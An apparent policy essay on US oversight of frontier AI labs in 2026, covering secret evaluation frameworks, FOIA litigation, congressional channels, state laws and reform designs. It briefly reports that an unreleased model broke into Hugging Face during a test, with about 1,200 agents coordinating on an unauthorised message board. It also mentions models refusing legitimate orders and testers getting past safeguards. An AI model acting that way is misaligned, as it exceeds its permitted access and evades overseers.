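By the summer there was better evidence that the government was changing what labs did. Under the export controls, Anthropic promised officials more access to future models, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is harder to say whether either change was against the public interest, because more testing of powerful models could benefit everyone.

### Giving a customer bad news

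Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded in July, when the fate of Fable 5 was still fresh in people's minds, that AI companies had to keep the government happy. A smaller lab with one large government contract would be in an even weaker position.

A lab under pressure can still give warnings. In March, weeks after the government had blacklisted Anthropic, the company told officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks more likely. But that warning also made the model more attractive, and the NSA was soon using it. A lab would find it harder to tell an agency that a model its staff rely on behaves unpredictably or works less well than they believe.

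The Washington ruling may have made it riskier for labs to be honest about their models' flaws. The court accepted that the department could exclude a supplier over fears about what the supplier might do to its model. If a lab tells the department that its newest model sometimes refuses legitimate orders for reasons the lab can't explain, the department gets information it needs, but it could also use the admission to argue that the supplier is unreliable. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to say as little as possible. No lab is known to have withheld such a warning.

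An agency that uses a model has reasons to keep quiet about the model's faults. Defence officials criticised Anthropic in public, but over who controls the product rather than its faults. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, some still said the company's position proved they couldn't trust it to be available when the military needed it, while others wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. An official who had spent months arguing for access would find it awkward to report that the model was unsafe or disappointing. Publishing its weaknesses would also help foreign services that might attack it.

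The job of Britain's AISI is to test models, and it has no contract dispute with the labs to win. In August it published embarrassing findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, along with its own mistakes. No American agency that uses the labs' models in operations is known to have published anything comparable.

### Competence or capture

Defenders of close contact usually argue that officials can't oversee a technology they don't understand, and that most of the people who understand frontier models best work at the labs. Cairncross told the conference in August that a traditional regulatory regime for AI would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. He wanted a flexible structure in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

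Much of this is right. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI let CAISI's staff work with the system, and AISI could study how unrestricted models behave only because the labs trusted it with those models. An agency that kept its distance to stay independent would have learned much less. But Cairncross was also defending light regulation, and officials can have close contact with companies under strict rules too.

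In 1991 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. When the same people deal with each other for years and have room for discretion, they can solve problems together or do each other favours. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the cooperation but adding a public interest group with the same information as the regulator. The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump did not have that access in September, when they were still asking to read the framework. For frontier models, the proposal might mean giving a few outside experts security clearances and a right to object.

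The direction of officials' mistakes would help to distinguish competence from capture. Suppose six of an agency's pre-release assessments turn out to be wrong. If mistakes were equally likely to favour the lab or go against it, the chance that all six would favour the lab would be only one in 64. Even that result could mislead, because underestimated dangers often come to light, while exaggerated ones may never do so. It would be fairer to compare the agency's record with that of testers who don't depend on the labs. If both made the same kinds of mistakes, the models were probably hard to assess.

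It would also help to know how often officials' own tests contradicted a briefing, and what the officials did next. An agency that only repeats what it has heard may sound as knowledgeable in a meeting as one that is becoming more competent, but the more competent agency should catch more errors in the labs' accounts over time and treat similar models alike, whoever built them.

The most direct evidence about capture in the August framework is the draft that the three labs saw, the edits they sent back and the final text. If officials mainly accepted advice on storing models safely and logging who used them, the labs were supplying expertise that the government lacked. The evidence of capture would be much stronger if officials let the labs narrow the definition of a covered model or set terms that smaller competitors could not meet.

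## Who can question the decisions

Only someone with the power to demand the draft framework, the labs' edits and the final text could compare them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its decisions to the forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

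By this definition, publishing information isn't enough to make officials accountable, because there may be nobody able to question them about it. Consulting people in advance isn't enough either, so letting three labs comment on a draft did not make the White House accountable for the result.

Questioning a decision also requires knowing who made it. The Commerce Department sent the June letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a committee or a court knows whom to ask. Responsibility for the limited launch of GPT-5.6 is much harder to assign. Two White House offices requested it, two cabinet secretaries took part in the talks, and the White House later denied that anyone's permission was needed. Responsibility for testing is becoming less clear too, now that CAISI's staff also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

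### Nine questions from five senators

On 3 August 2026, the day a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), contains nine questions about how the government restricts AI models, including which officials make the decisions, under what legal authority, and how a company could challenge a decision. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

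The senators' most pointed question was about officials informally requesting changes to a model, perhaps backed by the threat of export controls. They asked which laws allow such requests and how the government records them. From a full answer, the public might have learned what OpenAI changed during its talks with officials before releasing GPT-5.6.

No public reply is known. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still pushing for answers.

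Republicans asked questions too. In June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI did not realise that its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Treasury Secretary Bessent to ask how any oversight scheme would deal with models that only a lab's own staff know about, and requested a briefing for Senate staff within 60 days (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

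Officials often speak more freely in a private briefing than in a letter, so Banks's staff might have learned more than the Democrats would have from a written reply. But nobody outside the room could have checked the answers or held officials to them later.

None of these senators could easily force a reply. The Democrats were in the minority, and committee chairs and majorities normally control hearings and subpoenas. Congress as a whole has more power because Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a senior official admitting that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

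Congress could therefore refuse a long renewal of the protections until it had seen Gold Eagle's terms. The threat would be awkward to carry out, since companies might stop reporting flaws and leave defenders worse off.

### What the intelligence committees may do

The House and Senate intelligence committees can get answers that other legislators can't. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Their members and cleared staff can read classified files. The committees also write the yearly bill that authorises the agencies' spending, which gives the NSA a good reason to cooperate.

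The duty to inform the intelligence committees clearly covers the NSA's use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It is less clear whether the duty covers the NSA director's finding that a commercial model is a covered frontier model, which looks more like regulation than spying. Other committees oversee other parts of the scheme, such as export controls (Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs) and CISA (the homeland security committees). An intelligence committee could therefore learn exactly what the NSA found in a model but very little about why Commerce blocked it.

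A member who hears something troubling in a closed session can question officials, ask for more documents or try to change the next spending bill. Telling the public is much harder. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to release classified information if it thinks doing so would serve the public interest. The president then has five days to object in writing. If the president objects, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. The House has a similar procedure. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their colleagues can still punish them for revealing secrets there.

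Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, ran into these limits in May 2011. He warned that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. They learned it two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

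Two of the senators who wrote the August letter were on the same committee. Mark Warner was its vice chair, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), and Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the effort, was a member. Officials may not have answered their questions in private either, or the two senators may have known some of the answers and wanted officials to give them in public.

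In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament similarly oversees GCHQ in private. It sends its reports first to the prime minister, who can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. Ordinary parliamentary committees can question the AI Security Institute's officials in public because the institute is not an intelligence agency.

### What a court can review

Judges can order officials to produce evidence and overturn their decisions. In August, a California judge overturned one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

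Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had made a formal decision that harmed it. A phone call asking a lab to delay a release leaves much less for a court to review, and a lab that agrees has little reason to sue. Even a formal export control is hard to challenge, because Congress exempted these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to contest agency decisions. A lab would mostly have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

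People who don't sell AI models can sue for documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Agencies must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the legal basis. It sued on 1 September.

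Protect Democracy is suing the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It claims that the agencies failed to treat its request for records as urgent and failed to hand the records over. The lawsuit concerns access to the rules, but it does not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold for covered models. Writing on the organisation's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously.

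State legislators and journalists are among those excluded. Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes many of the affected technology companies, supported the suit in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026). Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, which covers AI policy, also supported it in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026).

### Thirty records and no text

In mid-September the government produced 132 pages in response to the suit, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement between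 the two sides.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the records, which total 60 pages:

| What the government withheld | Pages | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a separate secrecy law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
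| 28 messages to labs naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a separate secrecy law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to information that is properly classified. In August a White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. It could have been properly classified later, because officials can classify a document after someone has requested it if a senior official takes responsibility for reviewing that particular document. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, when officials went over it with companies, everyone who learned the classified parts should have had a security clearance.

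The separate secrecy law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, whose protections Congress had to decide whether to renew. The government was therefore relying on the law to withhold information that Congress could have used in that decision.

The index describes the partners named in the 28 messages as "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The last message is dated 17 September, which suggests that officials were still approving individual partners weeks after they had finished the framework. The government identified only one record on the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle, the draft executive order. No record in the index is described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

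Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. A judge can read the documents in private and order the government to release any part the law does not protect, but judges usually defer to officials on what would damage national security.

The suit may also take too long to be useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Labs release major models every few months, so by the time a court rules, the government may have reviewed several more models under the same secret rules.

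### The coalition and the press

The 28 organisations warned of regulatory capture in a letter of 9 September that asked President Trump to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needed the text to write its own rules for frontier AI.

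As far as is known, the government has not published the framework in response. The groups can make the secrecy more embarrassing for the White House, but officials have no duty to answer them. Agreement between groups that usually oppose each other makes the request harder to dismiss as partisan.

The press has obtained more information about the framework than anyone else. But reporters can't compel their sources to answer, and readers often can't tell who the sources are or what they want. In Bovens's terms, the press can question and judge, but consequences follow only if another forum, such as voters or investors, acts on what it finds.

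The Hugging Face break-in shows how much more the public can learn when the people involved agree to an outside investigation. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks after the incident. METR and Redwood Research, both independent organisations, published their own analysis the same day. They reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

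OpenAI had invited the investigators, so the company still set the terms of disclosure. But outsiders could compare two detailed accounts of what went wrong. The government has published nothing comparable about its reviews of American models under the June order.

### Insiders who report wrongdoing

A lab employee or an official may know that a public account is wrong long before any senator or reporter does. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer placed by a lab inside the NSA might not qualify, and could not lawfully give classified information to a state official anyway.

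Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors at intelligence agencies can also take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

This channel is better suited to reporting lawbreaking than bad judgement, because the definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about policy. For example, an NSA analyst might think the agency should tell a software maker about a flaw that endangers hospitals. If the government's review process has approved keeping the flaw secret, the analyst's objection is probably a policy disagreement rather than an urgent concern.

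Officials can also obstruct the channel. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint that an inspector general had judged credible and urgent. The committees learned that it existed because the inspector general told them.

### What state laws make labs publish

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires some disclosure that does not depend on the federal government. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

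Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The public does not see individual reports, but the office has to publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in January 2027. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains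 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a lab follows its published framework, which readers cannot do.

The public learns much less from these laws about what a lab does with the federal government. Under SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a government test before release does not require a public report. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A lab therefore would not have to assess the danger from the NSA's lawful use of its model against foreign networks. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Congress could override state AI laws altogether.

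### A report with a classified gap

In a hypothetical case, a lab publicly reports that its safeguards stopped nearly every attempt to use a new model for hacking. NSA testers then get past the safeguards in an afternoon, find three flaws in hospital software and ask the lab to delay the release by two weeks. The agency classifies its findings, so they could be missing from the public record.

The public could still read the lab's report but would not know that the government's best hackers disagreed with it. Hospitals would not learn about the three flaws or know whether the agency had told the software's maker. If the lab announced a delay, customers might blame a shortage of computing power. The lab's own engineers might not learn how the testers beat the safeguards if the engineers lacked security clearances.

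The lab would also be in an awkward position, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but publishing a correction could reveal the classified result. The law allows a lab to redact information to protect national security, but the lab must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can. The lab could therefore remove its claim about the safeguards and explain why in general terms, which would at least stop it from misleading people.

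The agency would have good reason to keep its method and the three flaws secret until someone had fixed the flaws. It would have a much harder time explaining how attackers could benefit from knowing that the NSA had tested the model, when it did so, and whether it had asked for changes.

### Three hard cases for any reform

Most proposals for better oversight sound reasonable until they meet a case where somebody has a strong reason to resist. Three such cases are:

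- **A dangerous model.** A lab is a week from releasing a model that government testers think would help amateurs break into hospitals. The lab disagrees.
- **A lab out of favour.** A model is no more dangerous than its competitors, but its developer has quarrelled with the president and officials keep finding reasons to delay it.
- **A flaw worth keeping.** While testing an unreleased model, an agency finds a flaw in hospital software that it would rather use against foreign networks than report.

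| Design | Dangerous model | Lab out of favour | Flaw worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control | Works if the civilians have enough expertise | Little protection | Helps if civilians see the test results |
| Restriction power with disclosure and court review | Works well | Good protection if judges act quickly | No effect |
| Outside assessors and public criteria for partners | Better evidence, slower decision | Some protection | Little effect |
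| Notice to an independent overseer | Little effect on the release | Creates a witness | Helps most |
| Publication after a fixed delay | Too late for the emergency | Exposes unequal treatment afterwards | Puts pressure on the agency |

### Civilian control

Under civilian control, an agency with no spying mission would decide which models need review and what to do about them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in 2026, is linked to this approach. The Center for American Progress calls the bill an early attempt to deal with some of the problems of frontier AI.

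Having a civilian agency test the model would help most when the model finds a software flaw that an intelligence agency would want to keep secret and exploit. A civilian tester doesn't break into foreign networks, so it wouldn't have that reason to hide the flaw. Civilian testing would help less if the NSA got the model at the same time.

A civilian agency could also stop a dangerous model if it had the legal power and enough skilled staff, but CAISI has neither. It would need the NSA's help and would have to protect any secrets the NSA shared. More people would handle the model and the results, increasing the risk of leaks.

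Civilian control would do little to protect a lab that is out of favour. The Commerce Department, which is civilian, restricted Anthropic's models in June with no publicly known help from the NSA. A civilian official whom the president can fire may be as eager as a general to punish a critic. Congress would have to protect the agency's decisions from political pressure, for instance by requiring written reasons and giving labs a right of appeal.

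### A power to restrict, with courts watching

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, suggests that Congress might give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its action, the lab could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the president used, and would also cover open-weight models.

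This is the best of the five designs for the dangerous model, because officials could act within days without stretching export law. It also protects the lab out of favour, since a judge could ask why its rivals had escaped the same treatment. But the review would have to be fast, because the June controls lasted only 18 days and many courts would still have been arranging the hearing when they ended. Congress could require a first ruling within a week and let lawyers with security clearances see the secret evidence.

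Congress has limited power to override an executive decision. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has normally needed to pass a new law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration on the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution. A restriction that expired after a month unless Congress voted to continue it would be safer, although a divided Congress might let a justified restriction lapse.

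Disclosure could help attackers if it described how someone had got past a model's safeguards. Officials could immediately publish the legal basis for a restriction and describe the general danger, but withhold the technique until the lab had fixed the weakness. For an open-weight model, even a general warning might prompt people to download copies before the restriction took effect.

None of this would affect a flaw that an agency finds while testing a model and wants to keep secret, because the power covers only the release of models.

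### Outside assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research and development centres assess models independently, while federal officials with clearances keep the final decision. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit bodies that do research for the government under long-term agreements.

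The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A software company could then tell whether a rival had received special treatment.

A second team of experts could catch mistakes in the NSA's tests of a dangerous model. A second review would take time and money. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would keep the cost down, but a week might be too short for them to examine a model properly.

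The centres don't depend on AI labs for money, so a lab could not easily buy a favourable result, but they do depend on the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court, would choose which centres qualified. An assessor could still embarrass officials by finding that a disfavoured lab's model was no worse than its competitors', but only if somebody outside the government learned about the finding. The centres might also discover the hospital flaw, but the proposal does not require them to report it to the software's maker.

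### Telling an overseer on the same day

A lab that briefed a security agency could be required to send the same information to an independent overseer on the same day. The overseer might be an inspector general, a retired judge with technical staff, or cleared staff working for both parties in Congress. Officials would also have to record any changes or delays they requested. In Britain, a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, already provides similar oversight of how GCHQ decides which software flaws to keep secret.

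The overseer would be most useful when an agency wanted to keep a software flaw secret. If the first report listed a flaw in hospital software, the overseer could ask a month later whether anyone had told the software's maker. The overseer would miss flaws the agency found later unless the agency had to report those too. Separating the people who evaluate a model from those who use it for spying would make the agency's answers easier to check.

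The overseer would have records of how officials had treated different companies, so it could check whether a lab out of favour had been treated differently, even if the lab was too frightened to complain. Its questions would matter less in the week before a dangerous release, when somebody has to decide quickly.

How much briefing an overseer adds to the risk of a leak depends on how many organisations already know the secret. Suppose each organisation that knows it has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given month. If only the NSA knows, adding an overseer roughly doubles the monthly risk, from 1 to 2 per cent. If 50 trusted companies already know, adding an overseer raises the risk from 39.5 to 40.1 per cent. It would be hard to justify excluding an overseer on grounds of secrecy after giving the same information to 50 companies.

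An overseer who can only ask questions is also easy to ignore. Congress could let the overseer refer disputes to a court or demand a written answer from the agency's head. The overseer would need protection from dismissal too. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night.

### Publishing after a fixed delay

The government could also publish an account of each review a set time, say 90 days, after the model's release. The account would give the dates of briefings and tests, name the officials responsible, explain any restriction or requested change, and state how many flaws the agency had reported or kept. With a 90-day delay, the public would have read about the review of Fable 5 on 7 September 2026 and the review of GPT-5.6 on 7 October.

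Disclosure after ninety days would come too late to affect the release of a dangerous model, but officials who know that their reasons will become public may be more careful with them. A disfavoured lab would get no compensation for lost sales, though it could show that officials had held its model for six weeks and a competitor's for two. An agency could still keep the hospital flaw secret, but it would have to include the flaw in a published total, and Congress could ask about any sudden rise.

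Some details, such as how to attack old hospital equipment that nobody can patch, would still be dangerous after 90 days. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from accounts of many reviews which kinds of attack the NSA is good at testing. Officials would therefore need a way to keep particular details secret for longer.

If the agency could approve its own extensions, it would probably approve most of them. An overseer who had received the original briefing could decide instead, and would already know which flaw the agency meant. The agency would have to justify each detail it wanted to withhold, and the rest of the account would come out on time.
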